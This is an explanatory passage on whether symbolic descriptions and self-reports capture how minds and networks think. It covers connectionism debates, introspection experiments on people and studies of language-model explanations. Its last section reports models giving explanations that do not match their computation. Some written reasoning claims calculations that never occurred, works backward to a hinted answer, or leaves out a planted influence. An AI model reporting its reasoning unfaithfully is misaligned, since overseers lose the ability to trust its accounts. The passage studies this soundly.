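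A symbolic description would fail to capture an analog system only if the digits it leaves out affected what the system does. Noise usually prevents this. If random disturbances blur a voltage between 0 and 1 volt by about a thousandth of a volt, only about 1,000 values are distinguishable, and ten binary digits are enough to tell them apart. Some systems magnify tiny differences. If a difference doubles at every step, predicting one more step takes one more binary digit of the starting value, so predicting 100 more steps takes 100 more digits. A finished run has a finite number of steps, so a report on it needs only a finite number of digits.

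A process might also be non-computable, meaning that no program could calculate its results. Roger Penrose suspected that the brain contains such a process, but nobody has shown that any physical process is non-computable. Even a non-computable process may still have an exact description. Suppose a device could take the text of any program and correctly report whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can do this, but the previous sentence states exactly what the device would do. To escape every symbolic description, a process would have to follow no law that can be stated in finitely many symbols and depend on unlimited detail that noise doesn't wipe out. There is no good evidence of such a process in people, and a digital network can't contain one.

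### Exact laws with no familiar names

A physicist who says "I used Ohm's law" may be roughly describing processing that follows quite different laws. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) makes the classic case for this possibility. Connectionism is the approach that explains thinking with neural networks. The article sets out what such explanations would look like if the approach succeeded, but explicitly doesn't argue that it will.

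Smolensky distinguishes conscious rule-following from intuition. A description in terms of rules closely fits a novice who works through a written procedure one rule at a time. Intuition covers almost all skilled performance, including perception and fluent speech. Smolensky hypothesizes that it comes from a network in which a familiar concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. In his view, exact laws govern the units, but any account in terms of the familiar concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

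The word "coffee" is the same in every sentence, but the network represents coffee with a family of similar patterns. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern for coffee that includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. The same subtraction for a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, would leave a different pattern.

Smolensky's best example is a small network that answers questions about an electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Ohm's law says that voltage equals current times resistance. Each of the three can go up, go down or stay the same, which gives 27 combinations, of which 13 are compatible with the law. If current and resistance both rise, the voltage has to rise, but if one rises and the other falls, the voltage could rise, fall or stay the same. The network has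 units for permitted combinations like these, linked to units for the individual changes, but no unit contains the law itself.

The links act as soft constraints. Each pushes a unit toward being active or inactive, but other links can outweigh it. When the network is given a question, its units recalculate their values hundreds of times until it settles into a state that fits the constraints as well as possible. If the question has exactly one correct answer and the network has unlimited time, it always gives that answer, as if it had Ohm's law written inside it. If the question contains contradictory information, the network violates the law and satisfies as many constraints as it can. If it has to answer quickly, it may get an ordinary question wrong.

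Suppose this network could talk and said, "I applied Ohm's law." On well-posed questions, the sentence would correctly describe which answers the network gives, but only roughly describe how it reaches them. It would be roughly right because the many small changes in the units add up to larger commitments to parts of the solution, which come in nearly the same order as the steps of a rule-based program. Smolensky compares the relation to that between Newtonian and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws describe a falling apple very well, although the particles in the apple follow other laws.

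Saying that the network applies Ohm's law would mislead a listener mainly where that approximation breaks down. She would expect the network to reject contradictory information, and it doesn't. "I looked for the answer that fitted most of the constraints" would be a better report, so people can describe the general method of such a network in ordinary English. It is much harder to explain in words why the network settled on one particular answer when the constraints conflicted, because that may depend on small contributions from hundreds of unnamed links.

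### Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that people who understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs" because the mind recombines symbols. They thought that accounts like Smolensky's put the explanation at the wrong level. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they say that both sides accept that the mind represents things, but only the classical side is committed to representations built from parts, as a sentence is built from words. They called such a system a language of thought.

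*Systematicity redux* spells out the dilemma that Fodor and Pylyshyn pose for connectionists. If a network can't explain why these abilities occur together, it isn't an adequate theory of the mind. If it explains this by building a language of thought out of units, it is only a way of running the symbolic system. Connectionism can then at best fill in details about the neural hardware, according to a summary of their argument in *The architecture of cognition rethinking Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge* (2014).

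A network might run a symbolic system exactly, and this possibility is important for self-reports. The report "I applied Ohm's law" could then be precisely true, and the network's units would matter no more to that report than the PDP-10's circuits mattered to a 3-Lisp program's description of itself.

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) answered that connectionists had already built several networks with structured representations, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement. Smolensky answered that network states do have parts, such as the coffee pattern and the cup pattern, but these parts change with their context and don't separate cleanly. He agreed that if networks merely ran exact symbolic programs, he would have lost the argument.

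This makes the dispute an empirical one about each system. A symbolic description of a network is exact if a symbolic program reproduces everything the network does, including its errors, and approximate if the program matches only the correct answers. "It counted the letters" looks like an approximation for GPT-4, whose errors were not those of a program that counts one letter at a time. Symbolic descriptions of the model's other abilities might be exact. Neither side said that no symbolic description exists, and Smolensky pointed out that a symbolic program can simulate any of his networks, though its symbols would stand for activations and link strengths instead of coffee and cups.

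### Skills that people cannot explain

People often can't explain how they do things they do well. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of cycling. To stay upright at a given lean, a cyclist has to steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it won't keep a beginner from falling off.

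But Polanyi stated the rule. An observer may be able to describe a skill that the performer does not put into words. Likewise, English speakers say "big red bus" and not "red big bus" without being able to explain why, but grammarians have written down rules for the order.

This objection only partly succeeds. The cycling rule describes what the cyclist achieves, which in Marr's terms is the most abstract level of explanation. Her brain may never calculate the square of anything, so the rule might be wrong about her procedure. Someone would have to study her nervous system to find out. Polanyi was also right that a beginner can't learn to ride by reading the rule, but a description can be accurate without giving its readers the skill it describes.

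The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used expert skill to argue against symbolic AI, first in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later with his brother Stuart in *Mind over Machine* (1986). The brothers held that beginners follow rules but experts simply see what to do. If someone presses an expert for rules, as the builders of programs like MYCIN did, she falls back on those she learned as a beginner. In one demonstration, the chess master Julio Kaplan added up spoken numbers while playing at about five seconds a move. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the adding should have left him no attention for applying rules.

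Smolensky suggested how this could happen. Someone who follows a memorized rule has to retrieve it and keep it active while following it. Each time, she also strengthens direct links from situation to response. Eventually the links produce the response before she has retrieved the rule. Smolensky further proposed that people are conscious only of patterns of activity that extend over much of the network and last a relatively long time. A rule is such a pattern while someone is following it, but a practiced response doesn't produce one. If that is right, an expert asked for her method may be able to report only the old rule, which no longer produces her answers. Her report would be a confabulation, even if the rule gives the right answer every time.

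Kaplan's games are evidence that experts don't consciously apply rules at speed. They don't show that his brain applied no rules unconsciously, let alone that no symbolic description of his chess exists. Chess-playing neural networks have no written rules of strategy either, yet engineers can describe them in symbols by printing out every number in them.

### How much fits into fifty words?

A printout of every number would be useless as a self-report because nobody could read it all. Information theory offers a rough measure of this limit in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

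A word chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 carries at most log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, so fifty words carry at most about 664 bits. Real sentences carry fewer, because grammar and sense make some words predictable. A single activation made up of 4,096 numbers with 8 bits each can carry up to 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 bits, about 49 times as much. Fifty-word reports therefore can't distinguish all the states such an activation could be in.

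The activation can still be put into words with an agreed code that assigns a word to each block of bits. At 13.3 bits per word, its 32,768 bits would take about 2,470 words, which someone could read aloud in a little over a quarter of an hour. The message would carry every bit, but it would sound like "lantern seven beneath mustard". A listener couldn't understand it without decoding it, and probably wouldn't understand the decoded bits either.

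For a text of 1,000 tokens, a model with 60 layers produces 60,000 activations, and describing them all in the same code would take nearly 150 million words. But these numbers aren't independent. Someone who already has the model can recompute all of them from the text, so the six words "run the model on this page" are enough to specify the whole state to them.

A useful report also doesn't need to convey the whole state. Answering "Did you carry a 1?" takes one bit, so 664 bits can answer 664 such questions. Researchers have begun to measure how much of a real activation a verbal description preserves, which depends on how many of the activation's differences from other activations matter.

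Some information cannot be summarized. Suppose a program answers questions from a table of 1,000 random digits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word can encode four digits, so describing the table takes 250 words, and no method will reliably shorten that. A network might contain a great deal of knowledge that, like the table, has no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Yet the program can describe any one run very briefly, for example "I looked up entry 417 and found a 6." A system could therefore explain briefly how it used its knowledge even if it could not explain the knowledge itself briefly.

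### Ineffability as lost information

Xu Ji and colleagues use the same arithmetic in *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states* (2023) as the basis for a theory of why people find some experiences impossible to put into words. They measure the richness of an experience by how much information its state contains, which is the average number of bits needed to specify that state. They measure its ineffability by how much of that information is missing from a later stage, such as a memory or a spoken sentence.

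On their account, much of the loss happens before anyone speaks. They think of working memory, which holds information for a few seconds, as a system with attractors. An attractor is a stable state toward which a system moves from many starting points. A marble dropped into an egg carton rolls to the bottom of a cup, and its final position shows which cup it fell into but not where in the cup it first landed. Attractors make a memory stable, because small disturbances don't move the system to a different attractor, but they also erase the differences among the states that lead to them. Smolensky similarly described categories in networks as states that draw in many similar ones.

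A small example shows how the losses add up. Suppose an experience can take 16 equally likely forms, so specifying one takes 4 bits. Working memory has four attractors, each of which draws in four of the forms, so 2 bits remain once memory has settled. The person then picks one of two words, "pleasant" or "unpleasant", each of which covers two attractors, and this leaves 1 bit. Because 3 of the 4 bits are lost, a listener who hears "pleasant" can't tell which of eight forms the experience took.

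According to the theory summarized in *Now is the time*, the discrete symbols of language can't capture the high-dimensional structure of experience, and more is lost when speaker and listener think differently. Calling a pleasant experience "pleasant" is still accurate, because losing information makes a report less specific without making it false. A false report has another cause, such as attaching the wrong word to a state or describing a process that didn't occur.

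Ji and colleagues' theory explains why people can't fully describe their experiences, but not why they have experiences at all. A camera also loses information when it compresses a photograph, and nobody concludes from this that it has experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes problems about what the mind does from the "hard" problem of why any of it comes with experience. *The Elephant in the Mirror* quotes his list of the easier problems, which includes how people report mental states and how a system gains access to its own internal states. The theory addresses problems on that list.

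Some experiences also seem ineffable even when no information about them is lost in speaking. Suppose a paint manufacturer has numbered every shade that people can distinguish. A woman can then tell a man blind from birth exactly which red she sees, and he still won't know what it is like to see it. Ji and colleagues could reply that his brain can't use the number to get into a state like hers, so the loss is on the listener's side. That reasonably explains why communication fails, but it leaves open what he is missing.

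Researchers also disagree about whether people experience more than they can report. The philosopher Ned Block proposed that they do, but according to *From structure to experience*, it remains contested whether experiments can separate experience from access to it. If Block is wrong, some of the information that drops out before working memory was never part of an experience. The richness of an experience is also difficult to measure. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) argues that neural entropy, which reflects how varied brain activity is, isn't a simple index of richness, because it can be high both in experiences full of content and in states that have almost none.

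### New words for machine concepts

When people keep needing a long description, they usually invent a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose doing the same for AI systems, on the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol and went on to win the game. The program may have recognized a general pattern on the board that people still have no concept for. Calling such a pattern by a familiar name would be misleading. If a unit in a network responds to something like the emotional tone of a text, the label "sentiment" encourages people to assume that the unit tracks exactly what they mean by sentiment, while a new label would remind them to check.

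The three researchers concede that a long description in ordinary language may exist for any machine concept, but they argue that new words are more practical. Without the word "house", people could still describe houses, but they would find it tiresome and could not form words like "houseboat". A good new word also leaves out detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would be precise but too specific to reuse.

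To teach a model a new word, the researchers add a token to its vocabulary. They leave every existing weight unchanged and train only the new token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. In one early experiment, the language model Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The word was meant to stand for whatever Gemma rated as good. When asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma gave the results an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The difference was modest but in the right direction, even though training had never included the negated form.

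In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then tested whether a model could explain such words. They taught a small version of Gemma seven new words, training each on 2,100 examples of one kind of answer, such as short, flattering or deliberately wrong answers. They also asked the model what each word meant, though it had never been trained to explain them. Its definition of the word for wrong answers included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

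The researchers tested the descriptions by substituting them for the new words in requests and measuring how far Gemma's answers moved from its normal behavior toward the training examples. In this table, 0% means the answers match Gemma's normal behavior and 100% means they match the training examples.

| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
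| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, and much better than single synonyms. This fits the view that existing words may be able to express what a model has learned, but that sometimes many of them are needed.

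Some of the synonyms worked although they made no sense to people. The researchers call these machine-only synonyms. Gemma once gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. A person told that a style of answer was "lack" would learn almost nothing, so a word can pass this test and still be useless as an explanation to people.

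The test also can't show that a description is true of the model's processing, because it checks only whether the description produces the same behavior. In addition, a more powerful model wrote the long descriptions by summarizing Gemma's replies to twelve questions, which contained the new word in the phrase that triggered the behavior. The summarizing model could therefore have relied on how Gemma wrote instead of what Gemma said. The researchers suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

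Models have some ability to pick up new words from people too. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, tested language models on recent Korean coinages. In one analysis, five models could define only 13 to 30% of the words from the year their training data ended, but they could work out a meaning from a single example of use.

It is less clear whether people can learn machine concepts this way, because most of the invented words stood for qualities that people had chosen and already had names for. One exception was a word for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such an answer 67% of the time when the researchers asked for one using the new word, compared with 28% when they gave it five examples instead. People can now request this quality by name, but they may not be able to recognize it.

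The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and selected ones that seemed both new and teachable. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, but gave them no names or definitions for the concepts. After studying these examples, the grandmasters did better on new positions of the same kind.

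## How accurate are people's reports of their own thinking?

The chess grandmasters could probably have given a reason for preferring a certain move if someone had asked. People usually have an explanation for their choices, and psychologists have spent decades testing whether those explanations are true.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

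The two psychologists weren't sure why position mattered. They guessed that shoppers habitually look at everything before they decide, which favors whatever they see last. They also conceded that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

That excuse applies less easily to an older experiment they discuss. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Most people soon found the easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and Maier then asked for a different one. The hard solution was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other.

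When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier wandered around the room and casually set one of the cords in motion. They typically started building the pendulum within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they gave answers like "It just dawned on me." One participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned the moving cord.

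Some of the people who said the hint had helped may only have been guessing. Maier had also found that another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, was useless. He showed some people this hint before the useful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their responses, they usually don't consult a memory of what happened in their minds. Instead, they work out what could plausibly have caused the response, using theories of cause and effect that they share with the people around them. For example, a weight on a string seems like a good reason to think of tying a weight to a cord. Such explanations can be true, because many of the theories are good, but they aren't based on the thinking that led to the response. Similarly, the adding program that checked the last digits of a sum and printed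 a line about carrying could be right, but the line wasn't based on how the program had done the addition.

If that is right, an outsider with the same theories should do just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a woman's application for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. They varied five details, including whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent grades, and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers rated her on four qualities and estimated how much each detail had influenced each rating. Outsiders who never saw the application guessed how much such details would influence the ratings. The table gives the correlations.

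| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were right about intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good grades are considered a sign of it. But the outsiders' guesses about intelligence correlated with the actual effects at 0.98, so the readers' accuracy was not evidence of privileged access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a correct report as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

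### What a group average can hide

In 1978 the psychologists Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, and had defined causes so that people could not have access to them. They also reanalyzed the job-application experiment and found what they considered clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes.

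Part of the difficulty is that these experiments identify causes by comparing groups. Ericsson and Simon (1980) point out in *Verbal Reports as Data* that a person in one group can't remember why she behaved differently from people in another, because she never made that comparison.

In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Memorizing this pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20% on average. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs and instead gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide."

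On those averages, if 100 students had memorized a pair, 20 would have given the expected answer, and about 10 of those 20 would have given it even without memorizing the pair. For those 10, "My mother uses Tide" could be a complete and accurate explanation. The experimenters knew that the word pairs had influenced about half of the 20, but not which half, so they couldn't identify any particular explanation as false.

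A group result can still show that some reports are wrong. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. For one expected answer, the number of students who claimed an influence was 2.44 times the estimated number the pair had influenced. If that estimate is right, well over half of those claims were mistaken.

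The job-application results are harder to interpret because they compare average effects with average reports. Suppose half the readers liked the woman more for spilling the coffee, half liked her less, and every reader reported their own reaction correctly. The average effect of the coffee would be zero, and so would the average report. An outsider who guessed zero would match both without knowing anything about any particular reader. Each correlation in the table is also based on only five details, so a low one is weak evidence that people know nothing about what influenced them.

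### What passes through short-term memory

Smith and Miller recommended studying the conditions under which people have access to their thinking. Two years later, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a detailed model of those conditions. The model treats thinking as a series of operations on symbols, and Simon was also one of the two people who proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis.

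In the model, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time, and the person can put these into words directly. Long-term memory is far larger, but storing a new item there takes roughly eight to ten seconds of attention, and retrieving it later can fail. A thought that passes quickly may therefore leave nothing to retrieve. Some processes put only their results into short-term memory, not their intermediate steps.

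Ericsson and Simon illustrate this with arithmetic. When an adult adds 3 and 4, her short-term memory may hold "3", "4", "plus" and "7", but nothing about how she found the 7, because she looks it up in long-term memory. If she multiplies 17 by 45, her short-term memory will also hold intermediate results at various moments, such as the 3 she carries when multiplying 45 by 7, and then 315. The model predicts that she can report these steps if she thinks aloud.

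Someone adding 36 and 59 aloud might say "fifteen, carry the one, nine, ninety-five." Each word reports something she had in mind as she said it. If asked how she knew that 6 and 9 make 15, she can only answer that she knows it. A child who still counts on his fingers could say more. Practice removes steps from short-term memory, which Ericsson and Simon compare to compiling a program. The compiled version runs faster, but its intermediate results are no longer available.

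Recognizing a face is like the adult's adding 6 and 9. The early stages of recognition may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and they don't store the features they use in short-term memory. A woman who sees her friend Tom across the street can report that it is him. If she adds that she recognized him by his nose, she is inferring it, perhaps from what stands out to her about his face now. She might be right, but someone else looking at Tom could make the same inference.

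Thinking aloud is of little use as a report if it changes the thinking. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while working out which features distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 others worked in silence. Those who thought aloud took about 50% longer but solved as many problems. Asking for reasons has a larger effect. When Gagné and Smith required people to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, they solved it in fewer moves, which suggests that the reasons they gave were partly a product of the request.

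Some of the best support for the model comes from an experiment that had seemed to refute it. William Verplanck reported in 1962 that people who sorted cards into two piles, stating their rule as they went, chose the correct pile 71.8% of the time but stated a suitable rule only 48.4% of the time, so their stated rules didn't seem to account for all their correct choices. But someone who doesn't know the rule will still choose the correct pile half the time. If people knew the answer on a fraction k of the trials, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.718, so k = 0.436, which is close to the share of trials on which they stated a suitable rule. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people failed to put the card where they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials. However, they spoke before they acted, so stating the rule may have made them more likely to follow it.

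Ericsson and Simon also reexamined Maier's cord experiment. People who said the solution came in a single step didn't remember the hint, while everyone who described more than one step did. The model can explain this, since a hint that leads straight to an idea may stay in short-term memory too briefly for people to remember it. The people who credited the useless hint must then have reconstructed a reason, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought.

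The model risks being circular, because whenever a report turns out to be wrong, one can say that the information was never in short-term memory. To test the model, researchers need an independent way to tell what was in short-term memory. They have one for long multiplication, where the intermediate results are necessary, but not for choosing stockings.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon reply that, in their model, these are exactly the contents of short-term memory.

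People can misjudge even how long they took on a quick task. In *Limits on Introspection*, people did such a task many times and estimated their response time after each trial. When they did one task alone, their estimates closely followed their real response times. When a second task overlapped with the first, their response to the second was delayed, and they left this delay out of their estimates.

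### Explaining a choice one never made

Group comparisons can't identify which individual is wrong. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, avoided this problem by tricking each of 120 participants separately. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Each participant saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

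Participants noticed only about 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than about 26% even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Those who didn't notice explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong photograph had, such as earrings, so those features can't have been the reason for their original choice. The researchers call this effect choice blindness. They found that these explanations were about as specific, emotional and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices.

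The same group used the same trick in a supermarket in 2010, with 180 shoppers who tasted jams and smelled teas. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they missed it at least half the time.

These experiments show that people can sincerely give false reasons without noticing, but not that their explanations of real choices are false too. A remembered reason could sound like an invented one, so the similarity between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices people didn't make doesn't show that both are invented. The participants may also have liked both faces. "I like her earrings" can be a true report of what someone thinks of the photograph in his hand and be false only as an account of his earlier choice.

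In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs, but for some choices an interviewer guided people through a detailed description of how they had decided. In those cases, people detected 80% of the switches. The researchers concluded that people can gain access to their decisions with help. However, the interview may only have helped them remember which face they had chosen, which would be enough to detect a switch even if they didn't know why they had chosen it.

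Researchers know the cause of a choice even more directly in studies of split-brain patients. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibers that connects the brain's two halves. Each half receives visual input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left half controls speech.

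In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage patient known as P.S. They briefly showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed." The snow had led to the shovel, but the speaking half of his brain had apparently seen only the claw and what his left hand did. Gazzaniga attributed such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which makes up explanations for whatever the person does, and argued that everyone has one.

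This is a clear case of confabulation, because the experimenters had planted the cause themselves. It is less clear how much it shows about other people. Researchers have studied only a few of these patients in depth, all of whom had serious epilepsy before the operation, and P.S. was unusual in having some language in his right hemisphere. The separation may also be less complete than in the classic accounts. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report, in speech or with either hand, whether an object had appeared anywhere in their view and where it was, although they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. In an intact brain the hemispheres share information, so something other than their separation must explain why a person who gives a false reason doesn't know the true one.

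### Reporting a content and explaining a cause

P.S. could correctly name the claw and see that he had pointed to a shovel, but he was wrong about what connected the shovel to the pictures. The shoppers may have been right about more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical readings of the stocking experiment misidentify what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper who says that the pair on the right felt softer may be accurately reporting her impression, even though the stockings were identical. She may also be right that she chose the pair because of that impression, since the experiment doesn't rule out that the position of the stockings influenced her impression and that the impression led to her choice.

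She can't find the cause of the impression in her memory. Saying that position caused it means that she would probably have felt something different if the pairs had been in another order. She saw them in only one order and had only her own choice to go on. The experimenters could discover the effect because they had many people's choices.

MYCIN didn't need such a comparison, because it recorded which rule had produced each conclusion. People seem to remember many of their conclusions without a record of what produced them. They can still explain a choice correctly when they had its cause in mind. For example, a card player can correctly say that she played a trump because she had no cards in the suit that was led, since she looked at her hand and followed the rule on purpose.

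People can easily mistake a report of what they thought for an explanation of how they came to think it. Nisbett and Wilson asked an acquaintance how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he knew exactly how. He had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. He was probably right about the order of his thoughts, but he hadn't explained how he remembered his uncle's name.

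## Do language models explain their answers by what actually produced them?

Psychologists have mostly had to find the causes of people's choices by comparing groups or by introducing the causes themselves. With a language model, researchers can also look for the cause of a single answer in the model's computations. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, and Lindsey and colleagues checked this by tracing the computation that produced 95.

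### Two paths to 95

A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, made of 30 million simpler units called features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many respond to something a person can name. To learn what the arithmetic features respond to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. They then calculated how strongly the features active in one sum contributed to later features and to the answer. They dropped the minor contributions and mapped the rest in a diagram called an attribution graph.

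The graph for 36 + 59 contains two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit, much like a lookup in a memorized addition table. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds one for sums ending in 5.

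The model needs both paths to reach 95: one estimates the sum at about 92, and the other determines that it ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so the estimate can be off by up to 4 and still pick out the right one. The graph shows no step that carries a 1 from one column to the next. The estimate covers the whole sum, so it already includes the 10 that carrying would add.

The researchers also traced the sum in a conversation where they asked the model for the answer and then for a brief account of how it got it. The same kinds of features produced the 95, so the model had not switched to the school method. Its explanation was partly right, since it did look up the result of adding a 6 and a 9. But the rest of the explanation, carrying and adding the tens separately, has no counterpart in the graph.

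The two accounts also predict different results if someone replaces the model's features for "6 plus 9" with features for "1 plus 2" and changes nothing else. A system that carried would write 3, have nothing to carry, and get 83, while a system with the two paths would combine an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 3 and get 93.

Lindsey and colleagues made a similar replacement while the model was predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active there, because adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When they replaced it with the "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed to 1998. This confirms that these features control the last digit, but it doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because 9 plus 9 carries a 1 just as 6 plus 9 does.

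The graph also relies on an approximate replacement for the model and takes the behavior of the attention layers as given. It is good evidence that the two paths exist, but weaker evidence that nothing like carrying happened anywhere in the model.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. When a training text contains "36 + 59 = 95", the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make 95 more likely, regardless of which internal method produces it. When a text contains someone's explanation that they carried the 1, the algorithm makes those words more likely. No step in training compares the explanation with the method. A child learns the words and the method together, from a teacher who expects her to do what she says, but the model learned them separately, so it could become perfect at adding without its explanations becoming any more accurate.

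### Explaining is a second computation

A model explains an answer in further runs of the network, which can use activations left over from the original calculation but don't have to. It can produce a plausible explanation from just the question, the answer and general knowledge of what people say, much as the people who confabulated reasons for choices they hadn't made did.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is a different case, because the model then reads its own steps and can use them. Anthropic gives examples in which the written steps matched the model's internal processing and others in which they did not. When Claude solved a problem that required the square root of 0.64, researchers found features for the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no sign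 of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number.

### Planting a cause and counting the mentions

Tracing how a model processes even a short prompt takes a few hours of human work, so most studies use a quicker method. Researchers add something to the question that pushes the model toward a particular answer, and confirm the effect by asking the question again without the addition. Then they check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

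Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can omit a planted influence that changed its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer, and found that the written reasoning mentioned the hints the models used in only a minority of cases.

Those two studies examined reasoning written before the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applied the method to explanations given afterward. It tested four small, openly available models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Each question began with a sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed it and concluded that a particular option, such as (C), was correct, but that answer was always wrong.

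The sentence raised how often models chose the expert's wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three of the models and by about 30 points in the smallest. Each model then explained its choice by continuing a prompt that ended with "Why did you choose (C)? Because". Three models credited the expert in fewer than 2% of their explanations, and the largest did so in 6.4%.

Eftekharizadeh checked the automatic count by searching all 8,464 explanations for mentions it had missed, and found eight. The count missed seven of them because the 48-token limit cut the explanation off just before the word that would have identified the mention. The limit may also have cut off some explanations before they mentioned the expert at all.

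The largest model's higher rate of mentioning the expert is also less encouraging than it looks. Every prompt asked the model to justify the expert's answer, even if the model had chosen a different one. The largest model mentioned the expert in 16.7% of the cases where it had chosen a different answer, but in only 3.1% of the cases where it had followed the expert's opinion and should have said so.

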